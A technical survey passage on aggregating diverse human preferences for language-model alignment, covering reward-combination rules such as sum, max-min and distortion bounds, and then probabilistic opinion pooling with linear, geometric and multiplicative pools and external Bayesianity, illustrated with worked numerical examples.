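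Their statement is slightly too strong for orderings. The cube of the total, for example, orders responses just as the total does. But with a drift penalty, the trained policy also depends on the gaps between rewards, so a rule f that always produces the same policy must satisfy

f(r + c) − f(r′ + c) = f(r) − f(r′)

for any lists of rewards r and r′ and any list c of individual constants. A continuous function can do this only if it is a weighted sum plus a constant. Shirali and colleagues recommend equal weights, because counting some people more than others would need a strong justification.

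The noise assumption sets the unit of reward by assuming that a given reward gap makes every annotator equally consistent. But some annotators may answer more carefully than others. Suppose annotator 2's true rewards are 0, 4 and 2, but the annotator chooses with probability σ(gap / 2), as someone in a hurry might. The choice probabilities are the same as before, but the true totals are now 4, 5 and 4, so b should win.

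Adding fitted rewards treats consistency as a measure of how much people care. An attentive annotator with mild preferences can outweigh a hurried one with strong preferences, and someone who always makes the same choices has no finite fitted rewards. The weak point of adding rewards is the assumption that everyone's choices are equally noisy. Developers could partly test this assumption by checking whether some annotators are less consistent on every kind of question, including ones with clear answers.

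### Between the sum and the minimum

In Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, the sum and max-min are two cases of one formula. The method learns a reward for each of N annotators, then combines their rewards rᵢ for each response:

A(r) = (1/α) log((1/N) Σ exp(α rᵢ)).

At α = 0, the formula becomes the ordinary average. It approaches the lowest reward as α goes to −∞ and the highest as α goes to +∞. (It also has a counterpart for pooling probabilities.) Park and colleagues derive this family from six axioms:

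- *Monotonicity*: raising one person's reward and lowering nobody's makes a response better.
- *Symmetry*: only the rewards matter, not who gives them.
- *Continuity*: small changes in rewards don't cause abrupt changes in the result.
- *Independence of unconcerned agents*: someone who gives two responses the same reward has no influence on their ranking, whatever that reward is.
- *Translation independence*: adding the same constants to the rewards for two responses doesn't change their ranking.
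- *The Pigou–Dalton principle*: moving some reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, is an improvement.

The Pigou–Dalton principle excludes every positive α. At α = 1, rewards of 2 and 0 combine to 1.43, while the more equal rewards of 1 and 1 combine to 1, so the formula favours inequality. At α = −1, the unequal pair combines to 0.57 and the equal pair still to 1. The average is indifferent between them, so it satisfies only a weak form of the principle. Park and colleagues nevertheless allow any α, and their summarisation experiment includes α = 1 and α = ∞. (Their printed version of the principle leaves the gap between the two people unchanged, which must be a misprint.)

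Translation independence also needs correcting. In the paper, the added constants can differ between people, but the formula then satisfies the axiom only at α = 0. For other values, everyone's rewards must shift by the same amount, as the running example shows for α = −1:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards as given | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Add 1 to everyone's rewards | 1.75 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
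| Add 1 to annotator 1's rewards only | 0.77 | 0.86 | 1.24 |

The last change makes c win. At milder values of α, down to about −0.28, a still comes first, but a larger constant would reverse the result. For any negative α, a large enough constant makes annotator 1's term negligible, and the other two annotators both prefer c to a. Every member of the family except the average therefore needs a common zero, which comparisons can't provide.

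Park and colleagues treat the logarithm in the formula as optional because removing it doesn't change the order of responses, but removing it does change the gaps between them. With α at −1, β at 0.1 and equal base probabilities, the optimal policy favours a over b by 1.80 to 1 with the logarithm and 1.33 to 1 without it.

A second family replaces translation independence with *scale independence*, under which multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't affect the ranking. The combined reward is (1/(Nα)) Σ rᵢ^α, or the product of the rewards at α = 0. Setting α = 1 gives the sum, and the limit as α goes to −∞ gives the minimum. The Pigou–Dalton principle here excludes α above 1. This family requires positive rewards, so it depends on a meaningful zero.

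Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, use three members of this family: the sum, the product and the minimum. They assume that developers know which party each comparison came from and that all parties' rewards depend on a few shared features. They then learn a separate reward for each party and choose the policy with the highest cautious estimate of welfare.

In their example, half the population assigns three responses rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half assigns 0, 1/2 and 1. Pooling produces a 50–50 split on every pair, so an ordinary reward model can't single out the middle response as a compromise. With the labels, both the product and the minimum select it.

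That choice depends on where zero falls on each party's reward scale. If the second party's rewards are 1, 3/2 and 2, its choices stay the same, but the products become 1, 3/4 and 0, and the minimums become 1, 1/2 and 0. Both rules now select the first response, which is the second party's least favourite. The labels show two opposed parties, but selecting the compromise also requires assuming that the parties' zeros correspond.

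One way to set the zeros is to subtract each person's lowest reward before multiplying, as in John Nash's theory of bargaining. Adding a constant to all of one person's rewards then has no effect, but the result depends on each person's worst response. In the running example, everyone's lowest reward is already 0 and all three products are 0. If a fourth response gets −1 from annotator 2 and 0 from the others, annotator 2's rewards for a, b and c become 1, 3 and 2 after the subtraction, and a wins with a product of 3. This method therefore violates independence, because adding a response that nobody would choose breaks the tie.

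Asking annotators to rate responses against a fixed reference, such as a refusal to answer, would be more direct, but developers would still have to assume that a refusal is equally good or bad for everyone.

### Max-min training in 2024

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) were among the first to train language models for the worst-off group. They first sort annotators into a chosen number of groups by repeatedly assigning each annotator to the reward model that best fits their choices and refitting each model to its group. Training then alternates between finding the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and updating the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual drift penalty.

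In a small experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, 80% of the simulated preferences were for positive film reviews and 20% were for short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were positive and short. A review can easily be both, so this was a favourable case for finding a compromise.

A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and had GPT-4 play the annotators. GPT-4 also judged how often each trained model beat the original on 50 prompts. On the first of three datasets, the results were:

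| Training method | Win rate for group A | Win rate for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward, ten A for each B | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The other two datasets showed the same pattern. With ten times as many annotators in group A, the single reward did worse than the original model for group B every time. But the max-min models apparently learned from equal groups, so the fairest comparison is with the middle row. Max-min still did better for both groups on all three datasets, by 0.8 to 8 percentage points. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so these differences are only suggestive.

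Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that the policy trained on a single reward falls short of the best policy for a given group, and that the bound on the shortfall grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive. They call this an impossibility result. Any single policy, including one trained by max-min, falls short in this way when groups want different things.

Each group's reward model also has its own arbitrary additive constant, and training picks the worst-off group by comparing expected rewards across the models. Unless something fixes these constants, the choice of group depends partly on how each model happened to be fitted.

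### What comparisons show about welfare

Developers can't recover even the sum if they don't know which comparisons came from the same annotator. In the earlier population, 60% favour y over y′ by 2 points and 40% favour y′ by 4, so y wins with probability 0.536 but y′ has the higher average reward. If everyone instead favoured y by 0.143, y would still win with probability 0.536 but would also have the higher average reward. With one comparison per annotator, the two populations produce identical data, so no method can tell them apart.

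Halpern and colleagues point out that this can happen with any choice model in which the probability isn't a linear function of the reward gap. Shirali and colleagues prove a stronger version. Their proof replaces each person with γ people, one whose rewards are γ times as large as the original person's and γ − 1 who are indifferent to everything. Average rewards don't change, but as γ grows, every pooled probability approaches one half. The comparisons become almost indistinguishable from coin flips, so no method can always recover the right ranking from a fixed number of them.

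In the running example with γ = 100, all three pooled majorities shrink to about 50.2%, while the average rewards stay at 1.33, 1 and 1. The proof relies on a tiny minority having extremely strong preferences, so it does not rule out approximate methods where rewards have a known limit.

A second comparison from each annotator makes it much easier to tell the two populations above apart. If everyone were asked about the same pair twice and their errors were independent, people would give the same answer both times 50% of the time in the population where everyone favours y slightly, and 86% of the time in the divided population. In practice people would remember their first answer, so developers would have to use different pairs and assume something about how preferences for them are related. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions of this kind, two comparisons per annotator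 identify the whole distribution of types in the population, and that having each annotator choose the best of three responses can do the same.

They conclude that developers could then optimise any welfare function. This holds for the sum, but rules such as max-min also need the constants. A linear reward model sets these by convention, because it assigns everyone a reward of 0 for a response whose features are all zero. Moving the origin of the feature space can therefore change which response wins under max-min without changing anyone's choices between responses.

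Shirali and colleagues use paired comparisons for a less ambitious correction. Ordinary training in effect assumes that the pooled probability equals σ(m), where m is the average reward gap. They add a term for disagreement:

P ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) · V,

where V is the variance of the gap across people, and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. In the divided population, m = −0.4 and V = 8.64. The uncorrected formula gives 0.401 and the corrected one gives 0.606, while the true value is 0.536. The correction overshoots, but it does explain how y can win most comparisons with the lower average reward. Such large disagreements are a severe test, since the approximation is meant for smaller ones.

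Shirali and colleagues show that if every type of user judges each pair, developers can train the policy directly, without a reward model, and reach the best policy for the average reward. But their loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and they prove that no loss of this kind can use the rest and still reach that policy. To use all the data, developers have to train a separate reward model for each type.

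### How much welfare a rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the outcome can be when exact welfare cannot be known. They assume all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an annotator prefers y to y′ with probability σ(η(r(y) − r(y′))). A large η means choices follow rewards closely. A rule's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio between the highest achievable average reward and the average reward the rule achieves, given unlimited comparisons. Unlike the ranking by total reward, this ratio depends on where zero is set, so the results rely on a common scale.

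The proofs replace the logistic curve with straight lines. Let L = 1/4 and ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η. The first is the slope of σ at zero, and the second is its average slope between 0 and η. For any rewards u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(η(u − v)) − ½ ≤ η(Lu − ℓv).

If u is at least v, this holds because the curve lies below its tangent at zero and ℓ is at most L. If u is less than v, it holds because the curve lies on or below the straight line from 0 to −η. Averaging over annotators turns a statement about win probabilities into one about average rewards.

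Suppose a policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every alternative, as a maximal lottery does. It then does so against the response with the highest average reward, W⋆. If the policy's own average is W, the inequality gives LW − ℓW⋆ ≥ 0. The distortion is therefore at most

L/ℓ = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

No rule can guarantee a better result with one comparison per annotator. Suppose that a small minority gives a reward of 1 to one special response and 0 to the rest, while the majority gives 0 to the special response and a tiny reward to every other. With the right group sizes, every pair splits evenly, so the comparisons give no information about which response is special. If η is 5 and the tiny reward is 0.01, the minority is about 2.5% of the population. The special response then has 2.5 times the average reward of any other, but the rule can pick it only by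 chance, which is unlikely when there are many responses.

Without a drift penalty, ordinary reward training picks the response with the highest Borda score. For this method, Gölz and colleagues apply the inequality twice and get an upper bound of (L/ℓ)². One application compares the Borda winner with the best response. The other limits how good the average rival can be, since the Borda winner beats it at least half the time.

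| η | Distortion of the best possible rule | Upper bound for reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true distortion of reward training is strictly worse than the best possible. For large η, it is at least about η, which is roughly twice the optimum. With unlimited data, noisier choices allow better guarantees because the logistic curve is closer to a straight line over the relevant range.

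These guarantees are for the worst case, so a rule with a better guarantee can still do worse on a particular profile. Dividing the rewards in the running example by 3 corresponds to η = 3, so the best possible rule guarantees 60% of the highest average reward. Reward training picks a, which has the highest average reward. The maximal lottery has a better guarantee than reward training, but it picks c 72% of the time and achieves only 81% of the highest average reward.

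A limit on drift from the base policy can make reward training much worse. Let η be 10, and suppose that 9,998 of every 10,000 annotators give responses f, g and h rewards of 0.1, 0 and 1, while the other two give g a reward of 1 and both f and h a reward of 0. If almost every comparison involves h, and f and g each make up only 1 in 25,000 of the sampled responses, the fitted reward ranks g above f. This does no harm if the policy can produce h. But if the base policy hardly ever produces h and the trained policy must stay close to it, training shifts the policy from f towards g, even though f's average reward is 500 times higher.

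Gölz and colleagues prove that this loss can grow exponentially with η, while the game-based method that generalises the maximal lottery keeps the optimal bound under any drift limit. Their example of exponential growth requires developers to collect comparisons of responses that the base policy almost never gives. They leave open how badly reward training can do when the compared responses come from the base policy, which is closer to ordinary practice.

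A policy can do well on average across the whole population and still do poorly for some groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns one policy, which can depend on which of several listed groups a user belongs to. The policy approaches the optimal bound L/ℓ for every listed group at once, and training it takes one comparison per user. Users may belong to more than one group, so training a separate policy for each group would leave it unclear which to use, and training one for every combination would split the data too finely. The amount of data the algorithm needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though small groups require more.

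The guarantee improves when a group's members largely agree. If nearly all of them share a favourite response, and the drift limit lets the policy produce it, the group's distortion approaches 1. Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and separate ratings to measure welfare. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, against 1.28 for a maximal lottery learned from the whole population. The ratings provided the common scale that comparisons lack, assuming a given score means the same to everyone.

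## Pooling probabilistic opinions and external Bayesianity

Unlike rewards, probabilities have a natural common scale: they run from 0 to 1 for everyone, and each person's probabilities for the possible answers to a question sum to 1. Opinion pooling theory is about how to merge several experts' probabilities into one set. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, call it an "epistemically oriented counterpart" of Arrow's theory, because it deals with beliefs about facts instead of preferences. Their examples include a panel of climate experts reporting to a government and a jury deciding the facts of a case.

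Dietrich and List distinguish two standards for a pooling rule. The procedural standard requires the group's opinion to represent the members' opinions fairly, while the epistemic standard requires it to reflect the members' evidence. They argue that each standard favours a different kind of average.

### Arithmetic and geometric averages

Suppose exactly one of a finite number of possibilities is true, and expert i gives possibility x the probability pᵢ(x). An event is a set of possibilities, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities. Each expert has a nonnegative weight wᵢ, and the weights sum to 1.

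The *linear pool* is the weighted arithmetic mean:

P(A) = w₁p₁(A) + … + wₙpₙ(A) for every event A.

The *geometric pool* is the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities of single possibilities, rescaled by a constant k so that they sum to 1:

P(x) = k · p₁(x)^(w₁) · … · pₙ(x)^(wₙ) for every possibility x.

For now, assume that no expert gives any possibility a probability of zero.

Let three experts with equal weights assess three possibilities, a, b and c. (Their probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the three annotators' rewards in the running example.)

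| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Expert 2 | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 |
| Expert 3 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.665 |
| Linear pool | 0.393 | 0.290 | 0.317 |
| Geometric pool | 0.411 | 0.294 | 0.294 |

The pools disagree about b and c because the geometric pool averages ratios. Experts 1 and 2 each consider b 2.7 times as likely as c, while expert 3 considers c 7.4 times as likely as b. These ratios cancel exactly, so the geometric pool ties b and c. The linear pool puts c ahead because expert 1 considers both unlikely, so the difference between expert 1's probabilities for b and c adds little to the sum.

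### From eventwise independence to the linear pool

Two axioms single out the linear pool:

- *Unanimity preservation*: if all the experts have the same probabilities, the group has those probabilities too.
- *Eventwise independence*: for every event A there is a function D_A such that P(A) = D_A(p₁(A), …, pₙ(A)), whatever the experts' other opinions are.

Kevin McConway proved in 1981 that eventwise independence is equivalent to *marginalisation*, the condition that merging some possibilities into one before pooling gives the same result as merging them afterwards. This prevents whoever draws up the list of questions from manipulating the group's probability of snow by adding a question about hail.

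McConway also proved that linear pools are the only rules that satisfy both axioms, provided there are at least three possibilities and the rule accepts every combination of opinions, including those that assign zero probability to some possibilities. János Aczél and Carl Wagner had proved the same result a year earlier.

Suppose there are three possibilities. If every expert gives an event probability 0, the group must too. Unanimity preservation requires this when the experts agree about everything. Under eventwise independence, it also holds when they disagree about other events, because the group's probability for an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event.

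Let u be any list of probabilities, one per expert. Suppose the experts give a the probabilities in u, give b zero and give c the rest. The event "a or b" then also has the probabilities in u, and the group gives it the same probability as a because it gives b zero. So the same function must turn u into the group's probability for both events. Repeating this with other pairs shows that one function D applies to all events.

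Finally, let the experts give a the probabilities in u, b those in v, and c the rest. The group's probabilities for a and b must add up to its probability for "a or b", so

D(u + v) = D(u) + D(v).

D is never negative, and the only functions with both properties are weighted sums with nonnegative weights. The weights sum to 1 because the group is certain of anything that everyone is certain of. The argument fails with only two possibilities because there is no third to receive the remaining probability.

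A group might want to give each expert more weight on their own subject, but the theorem rules this out. If expert 1 decided the probability of a in the example, expert 2 that of b and expert 3 that of c, the three probabilities would sum to 2.17.

Dietrich and List doubt that eventwise independence is reasonable for every event. They see no reason why the group's probability of "snow or wind" should depend only on the experts' probabilities for that combination, and not on what they think about snow and wind separately. The linear pool can also make two events related when every expert considers them unrelated. Suppose one expert gives each event a probability of 0.9 and another gives each 0.1, and both consider the events unrelated. With equal weights, the pooled probability is 0.5 for each event but 0.41 for both together, instead of the 0.25 it would be if the events were unrelated.

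The geometric pool gives 0.25 in this case, but it can also create such connections when the experts distinguish finer possibilities. Dietrich and List add that a group need not preserve every coincidental lack of connection, so this objection to the linear pool is not decisive. The way the linear pool handles new evidence is a stronger objection.

### Updating before or after pooling

*Externally Bayesian Groups*, a 1964 RAND paper by the statistician Albert Madansky, proposes the axiom that a group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian, a person who uses Bayes' rule to revise probabilities in light of evidence.

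To state this exactly, let L(x) be the probability of the evidence if x is true, and assume it is positive for every x. An expert who learns the evidence moves from pᵢ to

pᵢᴸ(x) = pᵢ(x)L(x) / Zᵢ, where Zᵢ = Σ pᵢ(z)L(z), summed over all possibilities z.

A pooling rule F is *externally Bayesian* if, for all opinions and every such L,

F(p₁ᴸ, …, pₙᴸ) = F(p₁, …, pₙ)ᴸ.

The left side updates each expert's opinion and then pools the results, while the right side pools first and then updates. The experts may disagree about how likely each possibility is, but they must agree on L. A typical case is a group of statisticians who start with different views about a coin and then watch the same tosses.

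The evidence does not have to come with explicit likelihoods. Wagner (2010) shows that a pooling method for discrete distributions is externally Bayesian exactly when it commutes with a version of Jeffrey conditioning, a way of updating on uncertain evidence. In this version, the evidence determines how much each person's odds change, rather than their new probabilities.

Suppose the three experts see a test result that is half as likely if c is true as if a or b is true.

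| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, pooling first | 0.467 | 0.344 | 0.189 |
| Linear pool, updating first | 0.444 | 0.337 | 0.220 |
| Geometric pool, either order | 0.482 | 0.345 | 0.173 |

The order matters for the linear pool because the result surprises some experts more than others. Taking L as 1 for a and b and 0.5 for c, Z is 0.979 for expert 1, 0.878 for expert 2 and 0.667 for expert 3. Pooling first gives probabilities proportional to

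Σ wᵢpᵢ(x)L(x) = Σ wᵢZᵢpᵢᴸ(x), summed over the experts,

so it is equivalent to averaging the updated opinions with weights proportional to wᵢZᵢ. In the example, these weights are 0.388, 0.348 and 0.264. Updating first leaves all three at one third, so expert 3, who favours c, has more influence.

The changing weights make sense if the linear pool is interpreted as a mixture, where you pick one expert at random and then draw a possibility from that expert's distribution. Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012) describe it this way in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*. If exactly one expert had the right distribution and the group didn't know which, Bayes' rule would shift weight towards experts who had given the evidence a higher probability. Allard and colleagues reject this interpretation for geoscience, where each source gives partial information about the same piece of ground.

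A rule whose result depends on the order of updating and pooling is also open to manipulation. Faria and Smith (1997), in *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*, recount the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's observation that group members may try to gain influence by insisting that the group combine their opinions before it knows the outcome of an experiment. In the example, experts 1 and 2 would want to pool before the test, and expert 3 would want to wait. An outsider who controls when the group receives the result could also exploit this. External Bayesianity removes the problem, and the group need not meet again after every new result.

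With at least three possibilities, and leaving aside the case where one expert has all the weight, the two pools compare as follows.

| | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity preservation | Yes | Yes |
| Eventwise independence and marginalisation | Yes | No |
| External Bayesianity | No | Yes |

### Which rules are externally Bayesian

Let the weights of a geometric pool be any nonnegative numbers, and let W be their sum. Updating first and then pooling gives probabilities proportional to

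Π [pᵢ(x)L(x)]^(wᵢ) = L(x)^W · Π pᵢ(x)^(wᵢ),

where Π denotes the product over the experts. The constants Zᵢ disappear in the rescaling. Pooling first and then updating gives probabilities proportional to L(x) · Π pᵢ(x)^(wᵢ). If W is 1, the two are identical. If they agree for every L, then L(x)^(W − 1) must be the same for every x. That is impossible for evidence that favours one possibility over another unless W is 1. So the geometric pool is externally Bayesian exactly when its weights sum to 1.

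In *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, Genest (1984) proved that the geometric pool with nonnegative weights summing to 1 is the only externally Bayesian rule under certain conditions, which Faria and Smith set out. The quantity must be continuous, so that no single value has positive probability. Apart from the rescaling, the group's probability density at a point must depend only on the experts' densities at that point, and in the same way at every point.

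Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, extended the result. They allowed the formula to vary from point to point, and required only that the space of possibilities can be divided into at least four parts that are not negligible. The externally Bayesian rules then have the form

P(x) = k · g(x) · Π pᵢ(x)^(wᵢ),

where g is a bounded positive function and the weights sum to 1 but may be negative.

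The function g acts like an extra piece of evidence that the group always includes. Unanimity preservation requires g to be constant. Negative weights are possible but can give strange results. Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, the first expert considers a 1.5 times as likely as b, and the second considers it 4 times as likely. The pooled ratio is 1.5² / 4, or about 0.56, so the group considers b more likely although both experts favour a.

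The restriction to densities at a single point is a strong assumption, and without it other rules are also externally Bayesian. Shared evidence changes every expert's log-odds between two possibilities by the same amount, so the differences between experts stay the same. A rule could therefore give less weight to experts whose log-odds are far from everyone else's and still be externally Bayesian. Dietrich and List conclude that the extra conditions are technical and "arguably not independently compelling".

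*A theory of Bayesian groups* (Dietrich, 2019) avoids the restriction by also considering evidence that rules out some possibilities. Its theorem requires at least three possibilities, including at least one that every expert gives positive probability. Besides external Bayesianity, it assumes that small changes in opinions never cause jumps in the result, and that if all the experts consider every possibility equally likely, so does the group. The only rules that meet these conditions are geometric pools with nonnegative weights that sum to 1.

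If each expert's ratio of the probability of a to that of b is the same in two profiles, the profiles become identical once everyone learns that either a or b is true. The group's ratio must then be the same in both. Learning this doesn't change the group's ratio, so it must have been the same before too. The group's ratio is therefore a function f of the experts' ratios. The assumption about equally likely possibilities makes f the same for every pair.

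The ratio of a to c is the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c, so for any two lists of ratios s and t,

f(s₁t₁, …, sₙtₙ) = f(s₁, …, sₙ) · f(t₁, …, tₙ).

Taking logarithms turns this into Cauchy's functional equation, whose only continuous solutions are linear. So f(t₁, …, tₙ) = t₁^(w₁) · … · tₙ^(wₙ), which is the geometric pool. Continuity also excludes negative weights, because they would make the result jump when an expert's probability approaches zero. Shared evidence that doubles every expert's ratio of a to b must also double the group's ratio. Under this formula, such evidence multiplies the group's ratio by 2^(w₁ + … + wₙ), so the weights must sum to 1.

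The first step of this proof resembles Arrow's independence condition in that the group's comparison of a and b depends only on how the experts compare a and b. Here the condition leads to a family of reasonable rules instead of a dictator, because ratios contain more information than rankings.

### The veto of a single zero

If an expert with positive weight assigns zero probability to a possibility, the geometric pool does too, and no later evidence can raise that probability. The linear pool still gives the possibility a positive probability if any other expert with positive weight does.

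A very small probability has nearly the same effect. Suppose expert 1 lowers the probability of c from 0.042 to 0.00001 and moves the difference to a. The geometric pool's probability for c falls from 0.294 to 0.025, even though expert 3 still gives it 0.665. The linear pool's probability for c falls only from 0.317 to 0.303.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, defend the geometric pool's sensitivity to tiny probabilities when experts are *calibrated*, meaning that events they give a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, and so on. A calibrated expert who gives an outcome a tiny probability must have strong evidence against it. Suppose one expert gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%, and another gives them 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. The geometric pool gives the third outcome 94.6%. The linear pool gives it only 50%, which seems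 to waste the experts' evidence against the other two.

But people are often overconfident, and two overconfident experts can together rule out every possibility. The geometric pool is then undefined, since every product is zero. Allard and colleagues suggest keeping all probabilities between, say, 0.001 and 0.999. The pool is then always defined, but it is no longer exactly externally Bayesian, because evidence may push an expert's probability below the lower limit if the expert updates before pooling. Dietrich proves that a rule that accepts every combination of opinions, including those where the experts jointly exclude everything, can meet the theorem's conditions only by always adopting one particular expert's opinion.

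### How the possibilities are divided

The geometric pool violates marginalisation, so its result depends on how finely the group divides the possibilities. Suppose the group in the example only wants to know whether a is true and merges b and c before pooling. The geometric pool's probability for a then drops from 0.411 to 0.358, while the linear pool gives 0.393 either way.

Dividing a possibility doesn't change its pooled probability if all the experts agree on how to split it. But experts 2 and 3 disagree strongly about b and c, and a geometric mean is low when the numbers being averaged are far apart, so listing b and c separately lowers their combined share. A group could make an answer look less likely just by splitting it into versions that its supporters disagree about.

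Merging possibilities can also leave the experts without a shared likelihood. In the example, the test result is half as likely under c as under b, so its probability under "b or c" depends on how likely an expert considers each of the two. That probability is 0.87 times the probability under a for experts 1 and 2, and 0.56 times for expert 3. External Bayesianity doesn't apply to the merged question, because the experts no longer agree on L. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* describes this problem, and notes that researchers can then no longer summarise their evidence in a single number that suits every reader. It is therefore natural to divide the possibilities finely enough that everyone agrees on what the evidence implies for each one, though this may be much finer than the question the group wants to answer.

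With three or more possibilities, the only pooling rule that satisfies unanimity preservation, marginalisation and external Bayesianity is to adopt a single expert's opinion. The first two properties allow only linear pools, which fail the third unless one expert gets all the weight. Marginalisation seems to matter more when the list of possibilities is arbitrary or open to manipulation, while external Bayesianity seems to matter more when the list is settled and the group expects to keep learning.

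### Experts with private evidence

The arguments for unanimity preservation and external Bayesianity assume that the experts have the same information and only interpret it differently. Suppose instead that three experts start with a shared probability of 0.5 for some event, and each then sees an independent piece of evidence that raises their own probability to 0.9. Both pools give 0.9. But each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 9, so all three together multiply them by 729, and the group's probability should be 0.9986.

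In general, let the experts share a prior distribution p and hold independent private evidence with likelihoods L₁, …, Lₙ. Each reports an opinion proportional to p(x)Lᵢ(x). Someone with all the evidence would have probabilities proportional to

p(x) · Π Lᵢ(x), which is proportional to Π pᵢ(x) / p(x)^(n − 1).

The correct rule therefore multiplies the opinions instead of averaging them, and divides by the prior to avoid counting it n times. If the shared prior had been 0.9 and nobody had learned anything, the same three reports of 0.9 would give a pooled probability of 0.9.

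Dietrich and List derive this rule from an axiom they call *individualwise Bayesianity*. It says that a single expert learning something before pooling should have the same effect as the whole group learning it afterwards. To see what this implies, start with experts who consider every possibility equally likely, and call the group's opinion p₀. Updating expert 1 on evidence with L proportional to p₁ gives that expert the opinion p₁, and by the axiom it multiplies the group's opinion by p₁(x). Doing the same for the other experts gives

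P(x) = k · p₀(x) · p₁(x) · … · pₙ(x).

Only these *multiplicative pools* satisfy the axiom. The choice of p₀ then corrects for the shared prior.

With a uniform prior, the multiplicative pool in the example gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212, so it favours a more strongly than either average does. But it is unsuitable for shared evidence, because if all three experts update on the same test result before pooling, the pool counts that result three times. The probability of c is then only 0.033, compared with 0.119 if the group pools first and then updates once.

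Dietrich proves that no rule can handle both kinds of learning in general. If all n experts learn the same evidence, external Bayesianity requires the group to multiply its probabilities by L(x) once, but applying individualwise Bayesianity to each expert in turn multiplies them by L(x) n times. The conflict disappears if the evidence only rules possibilities out, because excluding a possibility repeatedly has the same effect as excluding it once. A group could in principle always arrange this by including every possible test result in its list of possibilities, but it would then need probabilities for everything it might ever learn.

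Real experts usually share some evidence and hold some of their own. Roche (2019), in *Composite Bayesian inference*, interprets the sum of the weights as reflecting how much the sources overlap. Using weights that sum to 1 in effect treats the sources as completely redundant, and tends to produce cautious results. Giving every source a weight of 1 treats them as independent, and may produce overconfident results. A sum in between is a natural compromise. With the prior of 0.5 and three reports of 0.9, equal weights that sum to 2 give 0.988. This is only an approximation. Dietrich and List point out that when some evidence is known to several experts but not all, the correct rule is more complicated than either kind of pool.

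### Choosing the weights

External Bayesianity fixes the sum of the weights but not how to divide them among the experts. The statistician Dennis Lindley objected that settling the weights in advance is perverse, since evidence may show which experts are better. The linear pool at least shifts weight toward the experts who expected the evidence, if the group pools opinions before updating on it. In the geometric pool, expert 3 keeps a weight of one third however badly the test result fits that expert's opinion.

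Faria and Smith give a partial answer for cases that involve several related quantities. If the experts agree on which quantities directly influence which, the group can pool their opinions about each quantity separately, given the ones that influence it. The weights can then differ between quantities and depend on the values of earlier ones. For example, a meteorologist might get the most weight on rainfall, and a hydrologist on flooding given the rainfall. The group remains externally Bayesian for evidence that doesn't change the agreed structure.

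Another option is to learn the weights from experts' track records. Neyman and Roughgarden give an algorithm that sets the weights of a geometric pool before each forecast and adjusts them afterwards. The error measure is the *log loss*, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Over T forecasts, the algorithm's expected total loss exceeds that of the best fixed weights by at most an amount proportional to √T · log T, so the average excess per forecast shrinks towards zero as T grows.

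The guarantee requires the experts to be at least approximately calibrated. Otherwise, an expert with at least half the weight could give the true outcome a probability of e^(−T), and the pool would then lose about T/2 or more in a single round. If the other expert gave that outcome an even chance and made perfect forecasts from then on, the algorithm could never catch up with that expert.

Learned weights are compatible with external Bayesianity if they come from earlier questions and stay fixed during the current one. If the same evidence changes both the experts' opinions and their weights, the result can depend on whether the group pools or updates first.

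## From pooled opinions to a pooled reward

Park and colleagues, whose family of reward rules includes the average and the minimum, also propose a different kind of feedback. Each annotator gives every response a probability that reflects how much they like it, instead of choosing one response. Developers then pool these probabilities as they would pool experts' opinions.

### Asking annotators for probabilities

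If annotator i gives response y the probability pᵢ(y), the pooled probability is

P(y) = k · (p₁(y)^α + … + p_N(y)^α)^(1/α),

where k makes the probabilities sum to 1. Setting α = 1 gives the linear pool with equal weights. The limit at α = 0 is the geometric pool, and the limits at −∞ and +∞ take the lowest and highest probability that anyone gives each response.

The training algorithm, POP-DPO, handles two responses at a time. Developers pool the annotators' probabilities for the pair and sample one response from the pooled distribution. They label it as chosen and the other as rejected, then take an ordinary DPO step. If the pooled probability of response y is q, the fitted reward of y minus that of the other response is log(q / (1 − q)).

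With the linear pool, q is the pooled win probability, so the algorithm aims at the same target as ordinary training. The geometric pool changes the target. For two responses it averages the annotators' log-odds, and under the Bradley–Terry model an annotator's log-odds are their reward gap. The fitted gap is therefore the average reward gap. In the running example, the pools give:

| | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
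|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.577 | 0.583 |
| b over c | 0.527 | 0.500 |
| c over a | 0.503 | 0.417 |

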